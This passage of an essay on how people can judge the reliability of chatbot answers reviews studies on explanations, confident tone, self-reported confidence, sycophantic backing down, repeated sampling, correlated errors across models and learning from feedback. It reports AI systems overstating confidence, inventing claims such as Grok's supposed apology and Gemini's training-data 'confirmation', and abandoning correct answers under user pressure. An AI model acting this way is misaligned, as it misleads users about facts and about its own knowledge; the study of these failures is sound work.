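Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the two-sided explanation helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. The one-sided argument slightly raised acceptance of wrong answers, but the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47%, and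 between 41% and 44% in the other groups.

The differences are also uncertain, because each percentage comes from about 100 judgments by 25 people. Chance could easily produce a gap of seven points, such as the drop from 54% to 47% with the two-sided explanation. The one-sided result is easier to believe because it is close to what Steyvers and colleagues found with models that also had to justify an answer they had already given. Participants who saw the one-sided argument had a 0.58 chance of judging a right answer more favourably than a wrong one, counting ties as half, compared with 0.59 or 0.60 in the earlier study.

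If we take the percentages at face value, whether a one-sided argument does harm depends on the stakes. For every 100 right and 100 wrong answers, it leads a user to accept about 14 more of the right ones and 4 more of the wrong ones. This helps her overall unless accepting a wrong answer does more than about three and a half times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, which might well be true of questions about drugs. The two-sided explanation would lead her to accept 7 more right answers and 7 fewer wrong ones, which is an improvement whatever the stakes.

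The woman with the tablets most resembles the participants who said they couldn't solve a problem. Those participants judged 47% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, 51% with the one-sided argument, 57% with the two-sided one and 59% with the full reasoning. Participants who said they knew the solution did best with no explanation, judging 80% correctly. The two-sided explanation seemed to make their judgments worse, with only 62% correct. Such cases were presumably rare, since the problems were meant to be too hard for participants to solve.

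Participants' feeling of having understood was a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged correctly 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged correctly 67% of the time.

### When a reader can check a step

Explanations are most useful when checking them takes much less effort than solving the problem. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). In five experiments, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system. In easy mazes, explanations did not reduce overreliance, since solving the maze took little more effort than checking the suggestion. In harder mazes, people who got an explanation accepted fewer wrong suggestions,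 and the benefit was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned more for being right, so overreliance seems to be partly a choice about effort.

Anyone who can see the walls of a maze can check a route through it. The woman with the tablets can't see what ibuprofen does to her kidneys, so she can't check an explanation of it. If the reply instead told her to look for ibuprofen in the leaflet that came with her tablets, she could check whether it was there.

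The same distinction helps to explain which mistakes people notice. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read a model's moral judgment about a picture and a short text, along with its reasoning, and said whether the reasoning contained an error. When the researchers had planted a contradiction, 69% reported an error, compared with 66% when they had added an invented detail and only 39% when they had removed an important step. About 15% reported an error in reasoning that had none.

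A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by looking at the picture the answer describes. But she can notice a missing step only if she knows it belongs there. A reply about ibuprofen that left out an important warning would read as smoothly as a complete one.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone. Participants' odds of reporting an error were about 39% lower when the wording included words such as "definitely" and "obvious" than when it was neutral, but the change in wording hardly affected how much they agreed with the judgment or trusted the system. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, wording strongly affected people's confidence in the answer. Those participants saw every level of confidence and could compare them, whereas each of Park's saw a single example. People also have their own opinions on moral questions, so they may depend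 less on the model's tone. A confident tone can therefore lead readers to look less closely and miss more mistakes, even if it doesn't increase their trust.

### Why a confident tone means something from a person

In *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, Vullioud, Clément and colleagues argue that people who speak confidently put their reputation at risk, which gives listeners a reason to believe them. In their experiments, participants got the same advice from a confident and an unconfident adviser, and were more likely to follow the confident one. When the advice turned out to be wrong, they trusted the unconfident adviser more. Confident advisers also lost more trust than advisers whom participants had followed because they seemed competent.

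This can make tone informative. Suppose a colleague gains one unit of influence each time she speaks confidently, but loses five units whenever people discover that she was wrong. If they always discover it, speaking confidently benefits her only when she is more than 80% likely to be right, so her confidence is evidence that she is right. If they discover only one mistake in ten, her expected loss is at most half a unit, which is less than she gains. She then does best to sound confident about everything, and listeners can't use her tone to judge whether she is right.

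*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) found that a mistake damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that people treat a speaker's confidence as a valid clue to accuracy until they learn how well that speaker's confidence matches the facts.

Some overconfident people escape the penalty, however. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) compared people who stated their confidence with people who showed it through their manner, such as their voice or posture. After learning that both had performed badly, participants thought less of those who had stated their confidence than of a cautious person, but still preferred those who had shown it through their manner to a cautious person. It is hard to prove what someone meant by a loud voice, but manner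 did count against people when it was clearly attached to a claim that could turn out false. *How online misinformation works* (2025) similarly describes how speakers seek "deniability" to protect their reputations.

### Whether a model pays for being confidently wrong

A chatbot's claims are in writing, so its tone can't excuse an error. "You can take ibuprofen with these tablets" is either true or false, whatever the tone. If errors have weaker consequences for a chatbot than for a person, there must be another reason.

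*The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of a model saying a meeting is at 3 p.m. when it has no access to the calendar. A person who did this would break the rule that you should have grounds for what you assert. The paper argues that models do it systematically because their training rewards answers that people like. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) adds that readers may base further conclusions on an overstated claim without anyone holding the speaker to account.

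A pharmacist who confidently gives bad advice may have to face the customer again, and will probably be more careful next time. If the woman stops trusting her chatbot, its developer may lose a customer, but the model will answer the next person in the same tone unless the developer changes the model or its instructions. Developers have reasons not to make that change. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance, and Steyvers and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences favours long, convincing explanations because people like them.

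*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that as few as five confidently wrong predictions caused a loss of trust that lasted over many later interactions. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) ran an experiment with 200 people, some of whom saw an AI system that gave its confidence as a percentage and overstated it. These participants learned to discount the system's confidence, accepting 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds and 19% in the last ten.

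But those participants learned after every round whether the system had been right. Jones and colleagues found that without this feedback, an assistant that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. People also have trouble noticing overconfidence. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of participants recognised that an AI system was overconfident. Participants followed its advice 70% of the time, compared with 57% for a system whose confidence matched its accuracy.

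So users do trust a model less when they discover that it was confidently wrong, and such mistakes do little harm to the model's standing mainly because users seldom discover them. These experiments didn't test whether lost trust leads developers to change how their models word answers. Some current models bluff much less than others, so developers can evidently reduce bluffing, but that doesn't show that they did it to protect their reputation. The woman would have good reason to listen to her chatbot's tone if its developer had made it sound more confident when it was more likely to be right, but she can't tell from the reply whether the developer did so.

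## Asking the system again, or asking another one

If the woman with the blood pressure tablets can't tell from the wording of the reply whether the chatbot knows the answer, she can ask how sure it is, challenge its answer, repeat the question in a new chat, or ask another chatbot. These checks work fairly well on people. Someone who is guessing will often admit it when pressed or give a different answer the next day, and an answer that two strangers both give is more likely to be right than an answer from one person.

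### Asking for a percentage

A pharmacist who says she is 90% sure has presumably thought about how well she knows the subject. A chatbot produces a confidence percentage the same way it produces the rest of its text, so the percentage is informative only if training has made it higher when the answer is more likely to be right.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a small forecasting model whose stated confidence was nearly accurate below 50% but too high above that. When it gave 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it gave 75%, it was right 44% of the time. The researchers also fitted a probe, a simple formula that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. The probe's binned calibration error was 4.4 points, compared with 9.3 for the stated figures, but both had about a 0.76 chance of rating a right answer above a wrong one. A user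 who knew this model's record could therefore read 93% as 70% and be nearly as well informed as by the probe. On questions from one news source, though, the chance for the stated figures fell to 0.59, and rescaling them would not raise it.

Other small models give confidence figures that are almost useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Probes on the same questions do better, so these models contain some information about their accuracy that their stated confidence doesn't reflect.

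Researchers disagree about which measure of confidence is best. APS's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, a column for psychology teachers, concludes that the percentages a model states are modestly informative but too high, and that its internal probabilities follow accuracy more closely. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites studies that favour each measure, and shows that which one does better can depend on how researchers compare them, even for the same answers. The dispute matters little to lay users because, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, they see only the text.

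The confidence figure a model gives can also depend on when in the conversation the user asks for it. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked several openly available models short factual questions and followed up with scripted messages. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, stated less confidence as the conversation went on, even when its accuracy stayed the same or improved.

### Why models guess and overstate

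*Position* (2026) reports that models are often overconfident and that reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards high-scoring outputs, can make their calibration worse. This may be partly because most tests reward guessing over saying "I don't know", as Kalai and colleagues argue, and because human raters generally prefer answers that sound confident, as the APS column adds. These tests also don't score any percentage the model attaches to its answer, so they don't reward the model for giving an accurate one.

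Developers could instead use a proper scoring rule, under which a model does best on average by stating its true chance of being right. One such rule scores a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, then penalises the model by the square of the difference between that score and its stated probability. If a model is right 70% of the time but always states 93%, its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.07² + 0.3 × 0.93², or about 0.26. Always stating 70% reduces the penalty to 0.21, the lowest possible for a model that states the same probability every time. *Position* bases its proposal for better-calibrated models on such rules.

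A user can tell a model that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. Tran gave Qwen2.5-7B this option on questions it had already answered right twice or wrong twice. It abstained on 94% of those it had got wrong, but also on 62% of those it had got right. At those rates, if 80 of 100 answers were right, the model would still give about 30 of the right ones and one of the wrong ones. About 96% of the remaining answers would be right, but the user would lose about 50 right answers.

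### Asking a model about itself

People also ask chatbots what they were trained on or why they made a mistake. *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which publishers accuse Google of training its Gemini model on copyrighted books. Their complaint quotes Gemini as having "confirmed" that its training text included N. K. Jemisin's novel *The Fifth Season*.

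An author usually knows whether she has read a book, but Ball argues that Gemini doesn't know whether a book was in its training text, because a model can't consult that text after training. Its "yes" would be evidence only if it usually answered "no" about books that weren't in the text. The publishers' lawyers reply that they also have long passages that Gemini reproduced word for word. These are much better evidence, since a model is unlikely to reproduce a long passage exactly unless the passage was somewhere in its training text.

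In January 2026, several news organisations made a similar mistake after people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of women and girls. They reported that xAI had admitted to lapses in its safeguards and was working on them. The supposed admission was Grok's response to a user who had asked it for a "heartfelt apology". xAI's press office had sent Reuters only its stock reply, "legacy media lies". Although Grok had no means of investigating what had gone wrong, it could easily write what a company might say after an investigation.

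If the woman asks her chatbot whether it is good at questions about drugs, it may repeat something its developer has published or produce a plausible self-assessment, and she can't easily tell which.

### "Are you sure?"

When asked "are you sure?", people usually stand by an answer they know but may back down from a guess. Early evidence suggested that the question was a poor test of whether a language model knows something. In the FlipFlop experiment, reported in *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) gave ten models seven kinds of question and challenged each answer in one of five ways. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points.

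The wording of the follow-up question made a large difference. Models changed 25% of their right answers and 36% of their wrong ones when asked a plain "Are you sure?" With "I don't think so, are you sure?", these figures rose to 54% and 69%.

Models were therefore only slightly more likely to back down when they were wrong than when they were right. Suppose an answer is 80% likely to be right before the plain challenge. If the model stands by it, the chance rises to about 83%. If the model backs down, the chance that its first answer was right is still about 73%, so a user who concludes that the model was only guessing will usually reject a right answer.

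More recent experiments show that a challenge can also help. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to four small open models and replied to every answer, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could then write up to a fixed number of tokens (chunks of text) before answering again. The limit ranged from 96 tokens, or about 70 words, to 1,024.

| Model and questions | Limit on reply | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
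|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, exam subjects | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, exam subjects | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, exam subjects | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, exam subjects | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 1,024 tokens | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |
| OLMo-2 7B, school science | 1,024 tokens | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 points |

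When the Qwen models had room to reason, they corrected many more of their errors, while the share of right answers they abandoned changed much less. The FlipFlop experiment limited replies to 200 tokens, which may be one reason its results were so bad.

Whether a challenge raises accuracy also depends on how often the model's first answers were right. If a is the share of first answers that were right, k the share of those that the model drops and c the share of wrong ones that it corrects, accuracy changes by (1 − a)c − ak, so the challenge helps only if a is below c/(c + k). On the exam subjects, Qwen3-4B started at 66%, below its limit of 43.2/(43.2 + 13.6), or about 76%, so the challenge helped. On school science, OLMo-2 started at 77%, above its limit of 74%, and its accuracy fell slightly, though the fall could be chance. A model's limit can vary with the questions. Qwen3-4B dropped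 far fewer right answers on the easier science questions, which raised its limit to 93%.

An apology in the reply is poor evidence that the first answer was wrong. On the exam subjects, OLMo-2 opened 80% of its long replies with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize", yet it abandoned only about 20% of its correct answers.

For short factual questions, Tran found that asking the models to answer again corrected almost none of their errors. Telling them they were wrong, without suggesting another answer, made them drop right answers but rarely correct wrong ones. The type of question may explain why Lee's results were more encouraging. A model can use reasoning to find the best of four options in a science question, but extra reasoning won't supply a date or name it never learned.

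The models did change their answers when a message contained another answer. When Tran supplied the right one, Qwen2.5-7B adopted it for 75% to 95% of the errors that remained after an earlier request to answer again, depending on the wording. But models also abandoned right answers when given plausible wrong ones. If the woman writes "Isn't ibuprofen dangerous with these?" and the chatbot agrees, it may only be repeating her suggestion.

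### Whether current models give way

Lee and Tran tested small models, which may respond differently from the ones behind popular chatbots. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model judged whether the actions in short moral stories were wrong, received a scripted reply from a user, and judged them again. Huang and Zhang measured the effect of the reply by subtracting the share of judgments that changed without it from the share that changed with it.

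Models that gave way when a user stated the opposite opinion often resisted when the user merely disputed the answer, and vice versa. The share of judgments that GPT-5 mini changed rose by 38 percentage points when a user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but by only 5 after a mild challenge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its judgments. A user who has learned what backing down means in one chatbot therefore can't assume it means the same in another.

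Backing down was some evidence that the model was uncertain. The effects were nearly 40 points larger on stories where the model's judgments had varied between attempts than on stories where they had always agreed. However, the most easily swayed models also changed some judgments on which they had been completely consistent, and these changes made up about half of the total effect.

The moral stories have no agreed right answers, so they don't show how often these models abandon correct factual answers. Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems. One model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any work.

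When a model shows its reasoning, users can benefit from comparing it with the final answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) applied repeated pressure to models that reason at length. The most common failure in the strong reasoners was that the written reasoning stayed correct throughout while the final answer changed to a wrong one. Polite challenges are also better than aggressive ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used eleven challenges, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately", and models gave in more often to the aggressive ones.

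### The same question in a new chat

Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, according to probabilities they calculate, so the same question can get different answers. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for the same man, a user could tell from the answers alone that at least two were wrong.

Asking again is a better test in a new chat, because a model tends to stick to an answer already in the conversation. Huang and Zhang placed a model's less common judgment in the conversation, then asked again without pushing back. The model switched to its usual judgment only about half as often as it would have answering afresh, and even less often when the conversation also contained reasons for the less common one.

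People tend to be reassured when the new answer matches the first. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), some participants who saw ten replies to one question took the replies' agreement as a sign of accuracy. One said that ten outputs gave "a little bit more confirmation".

How much confirmation repeated answers give depends on the model. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computer science course had collected, with 50 attempts at each question. The table covers very hard science questions with four options.

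| Model | Most common answer right, all questions | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Most common answer right on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% |

GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other most often, but agreement raised the chance of a right answer by only four points, the smallest increase. Disagreement was more informative, as the figures imply that when fewer than 80% of GPT-4.1's attempts agreed, its most common answer was right only about 35% of the time. In a smaller test with ten attempts per question, high agreement raised the chance of a right answer from 63% to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 58% to 64% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7.

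Repetition can't expose an error that the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further attempts all gave the same wrong answer. In the two model families they tested, larger models made far fewer of the errors that varied between attempts, but at least as many self-consistent ones. A standard method that measures how much the attempts vary ranked a right answer above a varying error 82% to 92% of the time. It ranked a right answer above a self-consistent error only 36% to 54% of the time, about as often as guessing would, or less.

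Asking again may therefore become less useful as models improve. Suppose a model makes 80 errors that vary when the question is repeated and 20 that stay the same, while its successor makes 20 of each. The successor is much more accurate, but repeating the question would miss half of its errors, compared with a fifth of the old model's. Tran found similarly stable errors in Qwen2.5-7B. Asking in a new chat corrected none of the 81 errors that had remained after one request to answer again.

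Users may also become more confident after follow-up questions without being right more often. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT. Its first reply was wrong in 13 cases, and participants accepted the wrong answer in nine of them, with an average confidence of 6.2 out of 7. Participants then tried follow-ups such as "I think you are wrong. Try again" or asked how confident the model was. They kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight. Some said they were more confident because ChatGPT had repeated its answer, and others said they were less confident because its answer had changed.

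The same researchers then gave 308 people single replies to difficult questions. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. However, these contradictions were all within one reply, and a user who asks only once doesn't see when another attempt would have given a different answer.

### What a second assistant adds

A second chatbot might catch an error that the first always makes. Their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct if they are often wrong together.

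Suppose two assistants are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They agree in 68% of cases, and their shared answer is right in 64/68 of these, or 94%. If the second is also wrong in half of the cases where the first is wrong, both are wrong in 10% of cases and both are right in 70%, so a shared answer is right 70/80 of the time, or 87.5%. If they are always wrong on the same questions, they always agree, and their shared answer is right 80% of the time, the same as either assistant's answer alone.

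| How the errors overlap | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 4% | 32% | 94% |
| Second errs in half the cases where the first does | 70% | 10% | 20% | 87.5% |
| Always err together | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% |

The difference between 94% and 87.5% can change what the user should do. If acting on a wrong answer would do nine times as much harm as acting on a right one would do good, she needs to be 90% sure, and only agreement between the independent assistants would make her that sure. Agreement also adds less confidence when the assistants are less accurate. If both were right only 60% of the time, like the imaginary system that answered questions about drugs, an answer they agreed on would have just a 69% chance of being right, even if their errors were independent.

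*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a general formula for the share of cases in which both are wrong. With error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between the errors, this share is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)). When both error rates are 20%, it is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, so the middle row of the table corresponds to a correlation of 0.375.

They measured such correlations for 15 open models judging whether statements were true. Choosing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, made the judgments only a little more independent. With one kind of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. In our example, that difference would raise the chance that a shared answer is right from 88% to 89%. These correlations come from probes of the models' internal activity on false statements, so they are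 only a rough guide to what chatbots would answer. The average correlation for the models' written answers was similar, at 0.25.

When a question has more than two possible answers, two assistants can both be wrong and still disagree, which makes agreement more convincing. But Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), who compared 71 models on four-option questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models often make the same mistakes. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. At that 60% rate, the assistants in the middle row share a wrong answer in 6% of cases, and an answer they agree on is 92% likely to be right. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so two leading chatbots may be less independent than their brands suggest.

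On some subjects, models' errors overlap more. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote didn't show which one. A user who already has a strong assistant can therefore do worse by letting several weaker ones outvote it.

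A second model is still probably a better check than repeating the question to the first. Tan and colleagues found that, on questions where one Qwen model made a self-consistent error, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. That figure only counts questions on which the Llama model gave the same wrong answer every time, so it could have been wrong less consistently on others. But a new chat with the Qwen model would have exposed almost none of these errors.

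### How people respond when assistants agree or disagree

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people in Japan to make predictions, such as whether someone in a census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made a first guess, saw the advice of one, three or five AI advisers, and then decided. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

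Three advisers led to better decisions than one on two of the three tasks, and five gave no further benefit. Participants usually abandoned a correct first guess when the three advisers were unanimously wrong, keeping it 21% to 42% of the time, depending on the task. When one of the three advisers agreed with them, they kept it 60% to 75% of the time.

Deferring to a unanimous panel can be reasonable. Participants' first guesses were right only 64% of the time, and on two of the three tasks their accuracy improved after they saw unanimous advice, even though they abandoned some correct guesses. Deferring would work less well if the advisers' errors overlapped more, and participants had no way to tell how much those errors overlapped.

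When five advisers split three to two, their advice didn't improve decisions, and some participants found the disagreement confusing. The woman with the tablets could still treat disagreement as a good reason to wait for the pharmacist. If two equally reliable chatbots disagree about whether she can take ibuprofen, each is only 50% likely to be right.

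## Learning from experience with a system

The woman with the blood pressure tablets will probably ask her chatbot about medicines again. After a year she may have had fifty answers, and her opinion of it will depend more on how well it seems to have served her than on how any one reply sounded. Her other checks are weak, but that would matter less if experience reliably corrected her first impressions. Whether experience does so depends mostly on whether she finds out which answers were wrong.

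### Four conversations and a test

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on this. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. One question asks which way a helium balloon in a car moves when the car accelerates (forwards). Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which in the first three experiments was always a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant adopted its answer.

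Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation and others didn't. The table shows how many adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and last question | Correct answers shown? | Model always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: participant was unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second: participant was unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
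| Third: participant was sure, and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Third: participant was sure, and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Participants who saw the correct answers followed a model with a good record far more often than one with a bad record. Among those who didn't see the answers, the record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The first two experiments took place at different times, but in the third the researchers randomly assigned who saw the answers, so differences between the groups can't explain the result.

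A high percentage in the table can be a bad result. On the last question of the third experiment, the model was always wrong, while participants had been right and on average 95% sure. The 67% are therefore people who gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. They had good reason to defer to the model, because it had been right on all four earlier questions, including two that they had confidently got wrong. But a good record also makes people more likely to believe a source's next mistake.

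Even without seeing the correct answers, participants noticed some of the model's errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the model persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth, and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Yet people who had resisted its false claims were just as ready to believe it next time. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

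### Why 61% still followed a model that had always been wrong

Most participants in the first experiment took the model's advice on the fifth question, even after seeing it be wrong four times in a row. They did so mainly because the researchers had picked a question that each participant was very unsure about. Average confidence was 21%, on a scale where 0% means a pure guess.

Someone that unsure might change their answer without any persuasion. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this as (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's confidence, which gives about 40% here. The model therefore added about 21 points to reach the observed 61%. In the third experiment, the formula gives about 3%, so the 21% who followed the discredited model represent an increase of about 18 points, though this increase could be due to chance (p = .067). By this measure, the model influenced people about equally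 in both experiments, and most of the gap between 61% and 21% comes from how much people doubted themselves.

People usually ask a chatbot about things they are unsure of, so the 61% is probably closer to ordinary use.

### Trust that starts high

For the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited adults online (average age 37) and showed all the decision-makers the correct answers. The adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. Across all five conversations, decision-makers ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% when it was a person. GPT-5 already had an advantage the first time it disagreed with someone, succeeding 83% of the time compared with 50% for human advisers.

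Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in language models starts high and is "lost rather than gained". This is mostly right, but a good record also seems to have helped a little. In an unplanned comparison, the model's success rose from 74% before it had any record to 90% after four right answers.

The gap between 83% and 65% doesn't show that people would believe a chatbot over a pharmacist, because the human advisers knew no more than the people they advised. About half the time, the advisers had to argue against their own first answer, and their messages were only a quarter as long as the model's. Even when arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model.

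Trust in the model also started higher and fell further. After a record of two right and two wrong, the model's success fell from 74% to 55%, while that of human advisers fell only from 50% to 45%.

### How far these results carry

The researchers chose questions on which intuition often fails. Participants got 49% right, no better than chance, and even when they were at least 90% confident, 45% of their answers were wrong. They had little knowledge to test the model against, and users may catch more errors on ordinary subjects. Jones and colleagues contrast their result with an older experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger, in which people learned which advisers were better without seeing the correct answers. Those advisers estimated the dates of historical events, and someone who doesn't know when the United States adopted its constitution can still see that 1450 is a terrible guess. When the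 choice is between "forwards" and "backwards", the wrong answer isn't obviously implausible.

The finding that people can't learn without feedback comes entirely from students at one American university, who were the only participants in the first three experiments. The fourth experiment gave every group the correct answers, so it didn't test this. No participants were rewarded for being right, so they may have thought less hard than someone with a real decision to make.

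The experiment also differed from everyday use in the model's instructions. A chatbot that makes an ordinary mistake may be more or less persuasive than one instructed to win an argument. The experiment also made learning easier than it usually is. No popular chatbot is wrong every time, so a user has to notice the difference between, say, 80% and 90% accuracy, which is much harder to see than the difference between always right and always wrong.

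### When people give up too soon

Well before chatbots, researchers worried that people gave too much weight to a machine's mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict from application forms how well business students had done on their course. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the student's true result each time. Others made their own predictions and saw the results, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's next ten predictions or their own, at a dollar for each one within five percentile points of the true result.

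The model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, and their own predictions $1.38. But participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform them. They rated their confidence in it at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.1 among those who hadn't seen it perform. Seeing their own errors hardly changed their confidence in themselves.

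The payments help to explain this. A model that earns $1.78 in ten rounds is close enough to be paid only about 18% of the time, so someone who watched 15 predictions would have seen about 12 misses. Few people could tell from those misses that they would have missed about 13 themselves. This can't be the full explanation, though, because the model also lost supporters in a task where people's errors were nearly twice as large as its own.

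These participants had ample feedback, and it led many of them to the worse choice. Users can learn from feedback on a system's errors how often it fails, but to decide whether to use it, they also need to know how often they, or whoever else they would ask, would have failed on the same questions.

Some errors also put people off more than others. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman report four experiments on blatant mistakes, which even people with little expertise confidently recognise. These mistakes reduced people's reliance on both a statistical model and a language model more than equally wrong answers that were harder to spot. Participants avoided another person who had made a blatant mistake in much the same way. The conference abstract gives no figures, so the size of these effects is unclear.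 They fit the finding that parents lost more confidence in the chatbot Dewey after strange errors than after understandable ones.

Aversion to algorithms may also be partly an aversion to whatever is unusual. In one of two studies in Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler's (2025) *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, 594 people read that an admissions officer or an algorithm had failed to spot 16 of 30 applicants who would never graduate. They rated how serious and worrying this was on a scale from 1 to 6. The average was 5.01 for the algorithm and 4.23 for the officer when the story described officers as the usual way of choosing students, and 4.91 and 4.60 when it described algorithms as the usual way. Chatbots are now an ordinary way to look things up, which may partly explain why Jones and colleagues found much more trust than Dietvorst and colleagues did.

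Underreliance still occurs. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the general public with people at the US Military Academy and found that both groups rejected an algorithm's correct advice more often than they followed its incorrect advice.

Most of these results make sense if people respond to the errors they recognise rather than to how accurate a system is. Suppose two chatbots each get 20 of 100 answers wrong, and a user spots ten of the first chatbot's mistakes but only two of the second's. To her, the first seems 90% reliable and the second 98%. She will prefer the second, though she would be relying on 18 wrong answers she hasn't noticed, compared with ten from the first.

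People may also adjust too little even when they know a system's record exactly. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, each success paid 50 cents, so a tool that succeeds 90% of the time is worth 45 cents on average, and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25. Participants bid 27 cents for the first and 21 cents for the second, a difference of only 6 cents when the values differed by 20. Some caution was sensible, since ten diagrams are a small sample and participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves. But the bids were too low after a good record and nearly right after a bad one, which is not what we would expect if people overreacted to errors.

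### What users say about hallucinations

Ryser and colleagues ran an online survey with open questions in December 2024 and early January 2025. They asked ChatGPT users how their trust had changed after "hallucinations", or plausible but false output. About 68% of users said they had come across hallucinations, 18% said they hadn't, and 14% weren't sure. Trust had not changed for 49%, had fallen slightly for 20% and had fallen a lot for 31%.

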